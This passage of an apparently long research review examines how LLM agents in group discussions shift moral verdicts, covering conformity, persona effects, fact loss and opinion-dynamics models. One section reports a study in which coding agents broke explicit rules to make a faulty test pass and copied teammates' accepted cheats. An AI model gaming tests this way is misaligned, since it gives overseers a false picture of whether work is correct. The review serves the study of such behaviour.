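| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
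| Empowered Persona (from BenchForm) | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection (from BenchForm) | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Across the first five remedies and the condition without a remedy, receptivity fell almost linearly as resistance rose. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off. They told the model to judge the question on its merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it still became less willing to accept correct answers. They argue that a model with no other evidence cannot distinguish a confident wrong group from a confident right one. An instruction can make the model more or less stubborn, but not better at recognizing when the group is wrong.

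Reasoning before answering gives the model its own evidence. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could work out the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed significantly. On the difficult science questions and on SimpleQA, reasoning showed the same trade-off between resistance and receptivity as the other remedies.

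Moral cases have no answer key, so nobody can calculate either score. The trade-off remains, because agents that resist an arbitrary majority will also ignore peers who raise an important consideration they missed. But designers can't tune the agents' stubbornness for accuracy, so its level becomes another arbitrary choice that can decide the verdict.

An agent can check some parts of a moral case, for example by rereading it to see whether Mara promised to feed the cat herself, or by testing whether it would apply the same principle to a similar case. Reasoning may help there for the same reason it helps in mathematics. It is less clear that reasoning would help an agent decide how much a breach of trust matters when no harm follows. Researchers could at least compare how often agents change their verdicts after seeing a peer's vote without reasons and after a peer points out a relevant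 fact they had missed. Agents on a good panel should change their verdicts much more often in response to the fact.

### When conduct spreads as well as opinion

Stating a verdict has no consequences for an agent, so an agent that yields in a debate might not change how it acts. Vaid (2026) studied conduct directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Coding agents received problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

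GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Among agents who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Approval explains part of the difference. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. The distinction between normative and informational influence fits these results well, since an accepted cheat suggests that the system tolerates cheating and also shows the agent a method that works. Agents could also infer this tolerance without a teammate. Of 68 agents working alone who read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated.

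Dissent reduced cheating, but less so when the record marked an earlier cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and restated the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

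These were programming tasks, and most of the experiments used a single model. Vaid measured what the agents did, so some of them might have condemned the cheat if asked for a moral judgment. Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that how models rank may depend on the setting, because another research team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

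## Moral verdicts before and after models talk to each other

In most of the conformity experiments, researchers decided what an agent's peers would say. Other experiments let agents discuss moral cases freely and compared the outcome with the answers models gave alone, to see whether discussion shifted verdicts and in which direction.

A *systematic shift*, in which discussion moves verdicts in one direction, is different from path dependence, in which the verdict depends on what the first speaker says. The model in the earlier example clears Mara in 70% of runs when it answers alone. If panels of its copies clear her in 95% of runs, discussion has caused a systematic shift, and two panels agree about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for two solo runs. If each panel instead follows its first speaker, the average stays at 70%, so comparing averages shows no change.

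A systematic shift can therefore make verdicts more repeatable, but repeatability doesn't justify them. A slightly different prompt might produce panels that blame Mara in 95% of runs. Both kinds of panel would look reliable, even though the verdict would depend on the prompt.

### Copies of a model accept more harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies. Their main dilemmas set a moral rule against a benefit to more people. In personal dilemmas, someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. In impersonal dilemmas, the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

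The models rated each decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). A lone model wrote one private argument and a rating. In a group, the copies spoke in turn for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus and to change their ratings if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a reflection with a final rating, which it was told the others would not see.

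On personal dilemmas, the groups were more willing than lone models to accept harm for the greater good. The odds that a group's rating exceeded any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high as for a lone model. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other, and ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not shift significantly.

All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. The last column of the table shows how each shift would change the ratings of a dilemma that the model, when answering alone, rates 4 or higher in 30% of runs.

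| Model | Increase in the odds of a higher rating | 30% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 times | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 times | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 times | 49% |
| QwQ | 2.0 times | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 times | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 1.8 times | 43% |

Alone, the models gave personal dilemmas average ratings between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ), below the neutral point of 4. If the groups had only exaggerated these initial views, their ratings would have been even lower.

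One published discussion shows how ratings can climb. In wartime, a doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and on both if the parent refuses to choose. Two copies of a model rated the acceptability of choosing 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6 over their twelve turns, each praising the other's last contribution. In the second round, one copy called the choice an act of "moral resilience", and both kept citing the phrase as a reason for leniency. In the private reflections, one copy stayed at 6 and the other went up to 7.

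A copy reflecting in private has no audience, so if it yielded only to fit in, it could go back to its own view. But it still reads what it and the others wrote, so it can also stick to its earlier position out of inertia or defer to the other copies' opinions.

The comparison also lacks Hao and colleagues' control, in which a model reconsiders alone. A lone model answered once, while a group member wrote six contributions and then a reflection, so part of the shift might have occurred without any exchange between the copies.

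### Human groups and the reasons for the shift

The experiment builds on *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), a study of people by Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. Human groups also accept more rule-breaking for the benefit of the many than individuals do, and the study suggested that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion. There is a faint parallel in the models' arguments. A program that classifies emotions in text labelled 39% of the lone models' arguments as disgust, but only 19% of the groups'. The difference may have little to do with the dilemmas, since agents in a discussion spend many of their words complimenting one another.

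A later human study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues used dilemmas that separate three reasons people may accept a harmful act: they care more about the consequences, care less about the moral rule, or are less reluctant to act. According to Keshmirian and colleagues' summary, human groups differed from individuals only in caring more about consequences.

Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models similar dilemmas and concluded that the shift arises differently in different models. With all models pooled, acceptance rose significantly only for acts that had the best outcome and broke no rule, which resembles the human pattern. GPT-4.1 groups, however, became more accepting of acts that broke a rule but had the best outcome. QwQ groups seemed to favour acts with the best outcome whether or not they broke a rule.

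The results on other scales also differ between models. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separately measures *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people for a greater good, and *impartial beneficence*, equal concern for everyone. Groups agreed more with instrumental harm for five models but not for Qwen3, which had the second-largest shift on the main dilemmas. Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more accepting of causing harm by acting, while Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of it.

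This is better evidence that the models differ than for any particular explanation of why. The paper reports that impartial beneficence rose overall, but its estimates for individual models show a fall in five of the six, including a very large one for Llama 3.3. It also describes the changes in QwQ, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as increases, but the coefficients for QwQ and Llama 3.3 are negative. If the estimates for Llama 3.3 are right, its groups accepted more harm while showing much less concern for strangers, which is not a general move towards utilitarianism.

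### Six models alone, with copies and together

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, tested six mostly small models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, on 90 statements based on the same Oxford scale. They asked the models to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 and give a one-sentence reason. Each model answered alone, in a group of six copies of itself and in a mixed group with the other five models. The groups debated round-robin for four rounds.

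Models answering alone received the same prompt as group members, including the statement that they belonged to a group. The first speakers' opening answers did not differ significantly from those of the lone models, so any later difference must come from the exchange or from answering repeatedly, not from the prompt.

Groups made up of copies of one model gave verdicts similar to those the model gave alone. On the original statements, only the Claude and Gemini groups differed significantly, and both differences were small. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence for these differences, because they treat the six final answers from each discussion as independent, although the agents had usually converged.

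Mixed groups moved further, and seem to have exaggerated lone models' tendency to reject instrumental harm and endorse impartial beneficence. If so, they became less willing to accept harm, while Keshmirian's groups became more willing. The two studies used different models, prompts and group compositions, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite shifts. But the direction in which discussion moves models' moral views evidently depends on the setup.

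Discussion also failed to make the answers robust to wording. Erisken and colleagues reversed each statement and its answer scale, so that a consistent model would give the same number. For example, they changed a statement that it is right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that yields a painkiller for millions into one that it is right to let the millions suffer instead. Most models' answers about harm changed substantially, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other, and groups' answers also changed with the wording.

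Erisken and colleagues had another model label the reasons agents gave for converging. It labeled the reason as peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude, 42.7% from Llama, 0.2% from Gemini and 30.7% from mixed groups. In a separate setup, where a supervising agent relayed summaries between the others, the share rose from 28.5% to 43.9% when the supervisor had secret instructions to talk the agents out of their first answers.

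The label is too broad to separate pressure from persuasion. The judge's instructions list "others make a good point" as a sign of peer pressure, but an agent convinced by an argument would write the same thing. The judge may also miss an agent that gives in without mentioning its peers.

Peer pressure can also occur without a systematic shift in answers. Claude reported by far the most peer pressure, yet its groups gave almost the same answers on average as Claude alone. Deference can bring the members of each group closer to agreement without moving the groups in a common direction. The averages don't show whether different Claude groups settled on different answers.

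### When a group decision exaggerates a preference

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models discuss 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. The models first voted privately and, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. They reached unanimity in 94.7% of cases. The odds of changing votes were about 27 times as high for models that started in the minority as for those in the majority.

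Todorov and colleagues took their dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. They could therefore compare how strongly people and models prefer, for example, saving humans over animals. The average gap between the models' preferences and people's grew from 21 percentage points before debate to 32 afterwards. For saving humans over animals, the gap grew from 3 to 37 points because the groups of models saved the humans almost every time. On age and gender, the groups' preferences moved closer to people's.

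Majority voting alone would produce some of the shift from graded preferences to simple rules that Todorov and colleagues attribute to debate. Suppose that in every dilemma four of the five models vote for the humans and one for the animals. Pooling the private votes gives an 80% preference for the humans, but a majority decision saves the humans every time. The study compares pooled votes with group decisions, so it needs a majority vote taken before the debate to isolate the effect of talking. The models' private votes matched the eventual group decision 83–96% of the time, which suggests that such a vote would often have had the same result.

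People's average preferences are not a moral answer key either, and Todorov and colleagues do not claim that the groups' decisions were morally worse.

### Debates between assigned characters

ADEPT, the panel for hospital ethics boards, gives its agents different ethical outlooks. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such assignments matter. The researchers took 131 relationship disputes that had divided human readers and created 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played these personas and used a five-point scale to rate whether the narrator or the other party was to blame. Pairs that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds.

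Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on opening stances. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Conscientious personas also assigned more blame, and open or agreeable ones less. Social class had no significant effect. For three of the models, every persona group leaned on average towards blaming the narrator, so persona affected the strength of that leaning more than its direction. Qwen3 more often blamed the other party.

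The personas also affected how debates ended. Authoritarian personas debated for longer and reached consensus less often. Personas low in openness or agreeableness rarely gave way, and when they reached consensus, it was more often on their initial verdict. Someone who assigns an uncompromising persona to one side of Mara's case and an agreeable one to the other may therefore give the first side an advantage before the debate starts.

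Agents became more confident during the debates, as measured by the probability they gave to their chosen rating. This happened whether or not they changed their minds. An agent that changed its verdict could end up more confident in the new one than it had been in the old one, so rising confidence doesn't show that a debate has led to the better answer.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the speaking order for each pair and found no significant change in confidence or in how often the pair reached consensus. Order could still have affected the verdicts. If the second speaker always adopted the first speaker's verdict, every pair would reach consensus in either order, but reversing the order would reverse every verdict. The agents did at least form an opinion before hearing each other, which removes one source of anchoring.

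### Facts that disappear during discussion

Groups can also change their verdicts because they lose track of the facts of the case. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split 710 contested everyday disputes into short factual statements, about 12 per case, and had GPT-5 mark the ones that mattered for the verdict. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned stance, wrote an opening message, and revised it over three rounds after reading other agents' messages.

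At the start, the agents' messages together contained every important fact. The table shows the share of these facts that at least one agent still mentioned later, when all agents could read one another's messages.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 78% |

In one case, a woman asks whether she would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, and to go on holiday without him. One agent began with six facts, but by its last message it mentioned only two of them and had reversed its stance.

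An agent may stop mentioning a fact without having dismissed it, and some shortening is natural in a conversation. But in this protocol, agents did not see the original facts again after the opening message. They saw only the question, their own last message and the other agents' messages, so once a fact was missing from all of these, no agent could bring it back. Discussions might lose far fewer facts if every agent could see the full case throughout.

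Agents lost more of the important facts when they talked to each other. On a second set of cases, taken from news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 percentage points of the important facts over three rounds of discussion, compared with 19 points when they revised their own messages without reading anyone else's. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing models from different companies slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

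Wan and colleagues then chose 100 disputes where almost all human readers agreed and a single model gave the accepted answer when shown the whole case. After discussion, the majority of agents gave the wrong answer in 19.2% of these cases, errors that ambiguity in the cases cannot explain.

Lost facts are a plausible cause, but the test doesn't isolate their effect. The single model was given all the facts, while the agents started with partial information and assigned stances, so some may have been wrong before the discussion began. And because the test included only cases the single model had got right, the group could match its score but not beat it. A vote before the first exchange would show how many errors the discussion introduced and how many it corrected. On the contested disputes, the group's majority usually matched the model's solo answer, so the loss of facts didn't make the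 verdicts random.

### Speaking order and repeated discussions

Averaging over many cases can reveal a systematic shift but not path dependence. The table shows which studies varied the speaking order or repeated whole discussions.

| Study | Speaking order | Repeated discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Not varied | Three per dilemma, analysed together |
| Erisken and colleagues | Shuffled for each new group, effect not reported | Twelve per statement, averaged |
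| Todorov and colleagues | Random in every round, effect not reported | One per dilemma |
| Liu and colleagues | Reversed for each pair, effect on the winning verdict not reported | The same pair in both orders |
| Wan and colleagues | No first speaker, but three patterns of who reads whom | None reported |

Shuffling the speaking order stops a model's place in that order from biasing an average, but an individual verdict still depends on that place just as much. Erisken's twelve groups per statement would be enough to estimate how often runs agree if someone compared the groups with one another instead of averaging them.

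Changing the speaking order means little when all the agents are copies with the same instructions, as in Keshmirian's groups, but the opening answer can still vary. In the wartime discussion, the first copy happened to open with a rating of 2. Researchers could restart that discussion many times from a 2 and many times from a 5. If the final ratings were the same on average, the rise to 6 would be a systematic shift that doesn't depend on the opening rating. If they differed, the panel's final rating of the parent's choice would depend partly on which rating the first copy happened to give.

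## Whether starting stances or the model's own leaning decide the outcome

Several studies give agents a stance, let them talk and check where the group ends up. Others let agents start from their own answers and count how often the initial majority wins. The results seem to conflict. Some groups drift towards the model's built-in leaning wherever they start, while others usually settle on the answer most members gave at first.

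An agent's first answer varies with random sampling, so if first answers decide the outcome, two runs of the same case can easily end differently. If the model's own leaning decides the outcome, runs will mostly agree, but the discussion will add little to the answer the model would have given alone.

### Two rules under which only starting opinions count

Researchers often compare these discussions with two rules from the study of human groups. The DeGroot rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, is the same repeated weighted averaging as in Lehrer and Wagner's model:

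xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also pulls each agent back towards its own starting opinion in every round:

xᵢ(k+1) = s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − s) xᵢ(0)

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At s = 1, the rule is the same as DeGroot's.

Suppose agent A rates Mara's blame at 90, while agents B and C both rate it at 20. Each agent gives half the weight to its own rating and a quarter to each of the other two.

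| Rule | Start (A, B, C) | After round 1 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 90, 20, 20 | 55, 37.5, 37.5 | 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, s = 0.8 | 90, 20, 20 | 62, 34, 34 | 55, 37.5, 37.5 |

All agents update at once, so none gains the extra influence that the first speaker has in sequential averaging. But the starting opinions and the weights completely determine the result.

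Under both rules, every opinion stays within the starting range. A weighted average of numbers between 20 and 90 can't be below 20 or above 90, so opinions are still in that range after the first round and, by the same reasoning, after each later one. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule only adds a starting opinion to the average, and that is in the range too. Language models sometimes move outside the starting range, as in the wartime discussion, where both copies finished far above their opening ratings.

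### Groups that move towards the model's own view

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested the DeGroot rule on networks of 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent started for, neutral or against on a topic such as euthanasia, veganism or Bitcoin. In each of 80 rounds, it read messages from its neighbours in the network and wrote a new one. Some agents were instructed to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and others 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored how favourable each message was.

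The agents usually converged, but when Yazici and colleagues used the DeGroot rule to forecast whether they would end up for, neutral or against, the forecasts were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The rule did predict how quickly the agents would converge, closely matching the number of rounds it took for disagreement to halve. This suggests that agents responded to their neighbours much as the rule assumes, while something else shifted the whole group's opinions.

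These forecasts were a weak test of starting stances, because the stances were random. With 20 agents split roughly evenly between for, neutral and against, the average stance was nearly always close to neutral, so it hardly differed between runs. A further 150 experiments provided a better test by starting with a large majority on one side. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the groups drifted in favour instead. A starting majority was therefore more likely to last when it matched the model's leaning.

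Wan and colleagues assigned each agent a yes-or-no starting stance and gave it only some of the facts, then compared the group's majority answer with the answer the same model gave alone. On everyday disputes, the majority after three rounds matched the solo answer in 66% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read one another. On news topics, the range was 59% to 75%.

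The solo model and the group can match more than 50% of the time by chance. If each answered "no" in 70% of cases, they would match 58% of the time even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. The higher match rates still suggest that the model's own leaning influences the group's answer, but the lowest could occur without that influence.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, measured how often a group's answers move outside the range they started in. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each candidate. Over five more rounds, each copy reread its own last answer, read one neighbour's, and answered again. With Llama 3.1 70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease moved more than 10 percentage points outside the range of the copies' first answers in 77% of runs. This happened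 in 27% of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3 32B.

To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a pull that doesn't depend on any opinion the agents have expressed:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)) + β (bᵢ − xᵢ(k))

The first sum runs over agent i's neighbours. The last term contains bᵢ, a "hidden anchor" that represents the agent's internal belief. It corresponds to a built-in leaning and is unrelated to anchoring on early speakers. If all three agents in Mara's case have an internal belief of 10, and α and β are both 0.2, they all end at 10, which is lower than any of their starting ratings. They would also end at 10 from any other starting ratings.

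Nobody can observe a model's hidden belief, bᵢ, directly, so Pokharel and Dantu inferred it from how the probabilities changed. For Llama, predictions that used beliefs inferred from some runs explained an average of 44% of the variation in another run's changes, compared with about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules. For Qwen, adding the belief made no clear difference on average, and for gpt-oss it made the predictions much worse. The support for hidden beliefs therefore comes from one model and ten medical cases.

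Even for Llama, there is another possible explanation, since agents that exchange evidence can have good reason to become more confident. For example, if a diagnosis starts at even odds and two agents each have independent evidence that would alone make it 60% likely, the combined evidence makes it 69% likely. Pokharel and Dantu also didn't test how far a copy's probabilities move when it reconsiders alone.

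### Groups that keep their starting majority

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer questions separately and then debate synchronously for three rounds. When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended unanimously, the copies settled on the initial majority's answer in 76% of cases for Qwen3.5 9B, 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for Gemma 4 E4B. These questions had reference answers and included some on ethics, but not the open moral trade-offs in the same collection.

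The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that starting answers decide the outcome. A group that adopted the first answer of one randomly chosen member would end on the majority's answer 67% of the time, since two of the three members hold it. Llama's result is statistically compatible with that rate.

When agents start from their own answers, the initial majority is itself evidence of the model's leaning. For the model that clears Mara in 70% of runs, three separate answers will split two to one for clearing her 44.1% of the time and two to one for blaming her 18.9% of the time. The majority therefore clears her in 70% of splits. A group that always followed the leaning and ignored its starting majority would still end on that majority's answer in 70% of splits. To tell whether a group followed its majority or the leaning, one would have to look only at splits in which the majority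 opposed the model's usual answer.

Starting stances had a more lasting effect in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Five copies of a model discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, with starting stances from strongly positive to strongly negative. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule described the discussions fairly well for four of the five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, but not for Mistral Large. Estimated susceptibilities averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, so agents gave their starting opinion a weight of 2% to 18% in each round.

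In this experiment, He and colleagues made it easier for starting stances to influence the outcome. They chose an invented topic so that the models would have no existing view of it, and in the Friedkin-Johnsen condition they kept each agent's initial opinion in its prompt throughout. After the discussion, they also chose the weights that fit it most closely, adjusting about 25 numbers to match roughly 100 observations. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights before the discussion and then forecast its outcome, which is a much harder test of a rule.

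### Estimating the influences together

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated several influences at once. Two copies of a model exchanged arguments for five rounds about one of twelve statements, such as "Abortions should be legal". Both had assigned opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). After every step, Brockers and colleagues asked each agent for its current opinion without leaving the question in its memory. They then modelled each change of opinion as a sum:

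change = α (partner − own) + β₁ (leaning − own) + β₂ (2 − own) + β₃ (opener's first opinion − own)

The first term is the influence of the partner's current opinion. The second is *topic bias*, the pull of the model's own leaning on the subject. The third is *agreement bias*, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. The fourth is anchoring on the agent that opened the discussion, which affects only the other agent. Each influence can fade over time.

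| Influence | Estimated size in the six models |
|---|---|
| Topic bias | Usually the largest, and the best single predictor in every model |
| Partner's opinion | Usually second, but tends to exceed topic bias in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Agreement bias | Rivals the first two in Llama, moderate in two versions of Mixtral, near zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok, negative in Qwen |
| Anchoring on the opener | Negative in five models, with very little predictive power |

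The negative anchoring doesn't mean that opening a discussion is a disadvantage, because the first term covers any ordinary influence the opener has on the responder. At the first step, the opener's current opinion is also its first opinion, so a negative β₃ mainly shows that the responder moved less towards the opener than the opener moved towards the responder. Both agents also had an opinion before they heard each other, whereas GPT-4.1 did not have one before it heard Claude in the round-robin debates where it spoke second.

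GPT-4o mini and Grok changed their opinions least. The partner's opinion mattered relatively more in these two models, partly because the biases had so little effect. Pairs of Grok agents stayed about as far apart as they started, so they largely kept their assigned stances.

### How conformity can amplify a slight leaning

Ashery and colleagues (2025) used artificial games to study collective behaviour in populations of language models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) extends such work to more realistic decisions. In one experiment, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents put together stock portfolios. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American companies grew into a consensus within one or two rounds. This was less likely at higher temperatures.

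Okawa explains the effect with a model that physicists developed for magnets. For a large group of identical agents choosing between two options, the basic version is:

m(next round) = tanh[(J · m + h)/T]

In Mara's case, m is −1 if everyone blames her and +1 if everyone clears her. J is the strength of conformity, h is the leaning, and T is the amount of randomness. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to +1. A small leaning stays small when J is less than T, but even a tiny one can grow into a strong group preference when J is greater than T.

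The equation can produce both of the results that seemed to conflict. The table shows what share of a group eventually clears Mara when T is 1.

| Share who would clear her alone | Conformity J | If everyone starts by blaming her | If everyone starts by clearing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 52% | 1.5 | 8% | 94% |
| 65% | 1.5 | 97% | 97% |

When conformity is weak, the starting stances have no lasting effect and the group stays divided. When conformity is strong and the model has almost no leaning of its own, the starting stances decide the outcome. If conformity is strong and the model has a stronger leaning, the group clears her whichever stance it starts with, and by a far larger margin than separate answers would suggest.

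In the last case, a group that starts by blaming Mara takes ten rounds to reach a majority for clearing her. Anyone who stopped the discussion after three rounds would conclude that the starting stances had decided the outcome. Real groups of three or five agents are noisier than this equation, which also leaves out their arguments, but the equation shows why the two findings are compatible.

### What differs between the studies

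| Study | Starting stances | Agents | Subject | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Assigned | 20 copies | Public controversies | 80 |
| Wan and colleagues | Assigned | Copies | Everyday disputes and news | 3 |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Own answers | 3 copies | Medical diagnosis | 5 |
| Batra and colleagues | Own answers | 3 copies | Questions with reference answers | 3 |
| He and colleagues | Assigned | 5 copies or 5 different models | An invented person | 20 |
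| Brockers and colleagues | Assigned | 2 copies | Twelve varied statements | 5 |

The topic under discussion probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can't pull a group towards its own view if it doesn't have one. In the experiments of Brockers and colleagues, pairs moved towards a strong opinion on topics with a scientific consensus and towards a more neutral one on matters of taste. Everyday moral disputes vary in the same way. GPT-4.1 generally leaned towards clearing the narrators of the forum posts, but it may be close to undecided on some posts.

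Whether the stances are assigned also matters. A model may drop an assigned stance because it never really adopted it. When Brockers and colleagues told Llama to believe that vaccinations were unnecessary, it once wrote a text defending vaccination instead, and the agent scored almost +2 on the pro-vaccination side before the discussion began. Drift away from assigned stances may therefore exaggerate how easily agents would give up their own answers. But a prompt that keeps repeating an assigned stance, as in the study by He and colleagues, can make the stance last longer than an agent's own answer would.

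Copies of one model share the same leaning, whereas different models may lean in different directions. Okawa finds that a mixture of agents weakens the build-up of collective bias. He and colleagues also tested a group of five different models and found that influence was very uneven. But each model had a different starting stance, so it is impossible to tell whether DeepSeek V3, for example, behaved as it did because of its training or because it started out strongly positive.

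Longer discussions give a model's own leaning more time to affect the outcome, but only while agents are still changing their minds. Batra and colleagues extended some debates to twelve rounds and found that 70% to 90% of groups, depending on the model, made no changes after the first exchange. So once agents have settled on a clear answer, the leaning may have little opportunity to overturn a majority that arose by chance.

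When a moral panel consists of a few copies that start from their own answers and talk briefly, as is typical, the outcome should depend mostly on how strongly the model leans on the particular case. If the model clears Mara 95% of the time, at least two of three copies will start by clearing her in 99% of runs, so the verdict will usually be the same whether the panel follows the model's leaning or the starting majority. If the model is evenly divided, the starting majority is a matter of chance, and a panel that follows it will reach each verdict about half the time. Path dependence should therefore be greatest on the cases where a single copy's answers vary most from run to run.

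### Whether convergence supports the verdict

If groups reach the same verdict from opposite starting points, the verdict doesn't depend on what anyone said first. It could still be wrong, because a mistake shared by every copy of the model would produce the same convergence. One of the Mixtral models that Brockers and colleagues tested drifted towards agreeing with each of two contradictory statements, that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and that he is not, regardless of the starting opinions.

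Training can also change the opinion that agents converge on. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages that expressed different opinions about climate change, and the agents drifted towards different opinions accordingly. In all five models compared without this training, even agents told to strongly disagree that climate change is an important issue drifted towards agreeing. After training on messages that shared the assigned view, such agents drifted towards disagreement. A company could therefore get a different stable "consensus" by training its model on different material.

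Nor does the number of agents who agree add much support. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters three agents are worth, using the correlation ρ between their errors:

effective voters = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions that initially divided the agents, three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

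A model's leaning can still be well founded. On settled scientific questions, the agents in the Brockers study usually moved towards the scientific consensus, and a model's moral leanings may likewise reflect much human experience and argument. But the fact that agents converge on a leaning is not a reason to trust it. In the medical discussions, Llama showed the clearest sign of a hidden belief and was also the least accurate model, with 43% of its groups choosing the correct disease, compared with 57% for the other two.

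If panels of GPT-4.1 cleared Mara from every starting stance, that would show that GPT-4.1 is consistently lenient toward her, but asking the model alone several times could show the same thing with less computation. Agreement between models with different leanings would be better evidence, provided it didn't depend on the protocol. In the forum debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the protocol largely determined which model's view prevailed.

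## Running the same discussion again

If discussion makes a model's moral verdicts less arbitrary, the verdicts from two separate discussions of a case should match more often than two separate answers from one agent. Few researchers have made this comparison, but the existing evidence suggests that discussion can raise agreement between runs, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what makes the agents change their minds.

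### The agreement that a discussion has to beat

Suppose a procedure clears Mara with probability q and blames her otherwise. Two runs match with probability

R = q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)²

Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when q is one half, and rises as q approaches 0 or 1. The table applies the formula to a model that clears her in 70% of its solo answers.

| Procedure | Clears Mara | Two runs match |
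|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of three independent answers | 78% | 66% |
| Majority of five independent answers | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of nine independent answers | 90% | 82% |
| Any number of agents who copy the first speaker | 70% | 58% |

Three agents that each speak three times produce nine answers, so their discussion should be compared with the row for nine answers. Anyone who can run that discussion could instead ask the model nine times and take a vote, so it should have to beat 82% rather than 58%.

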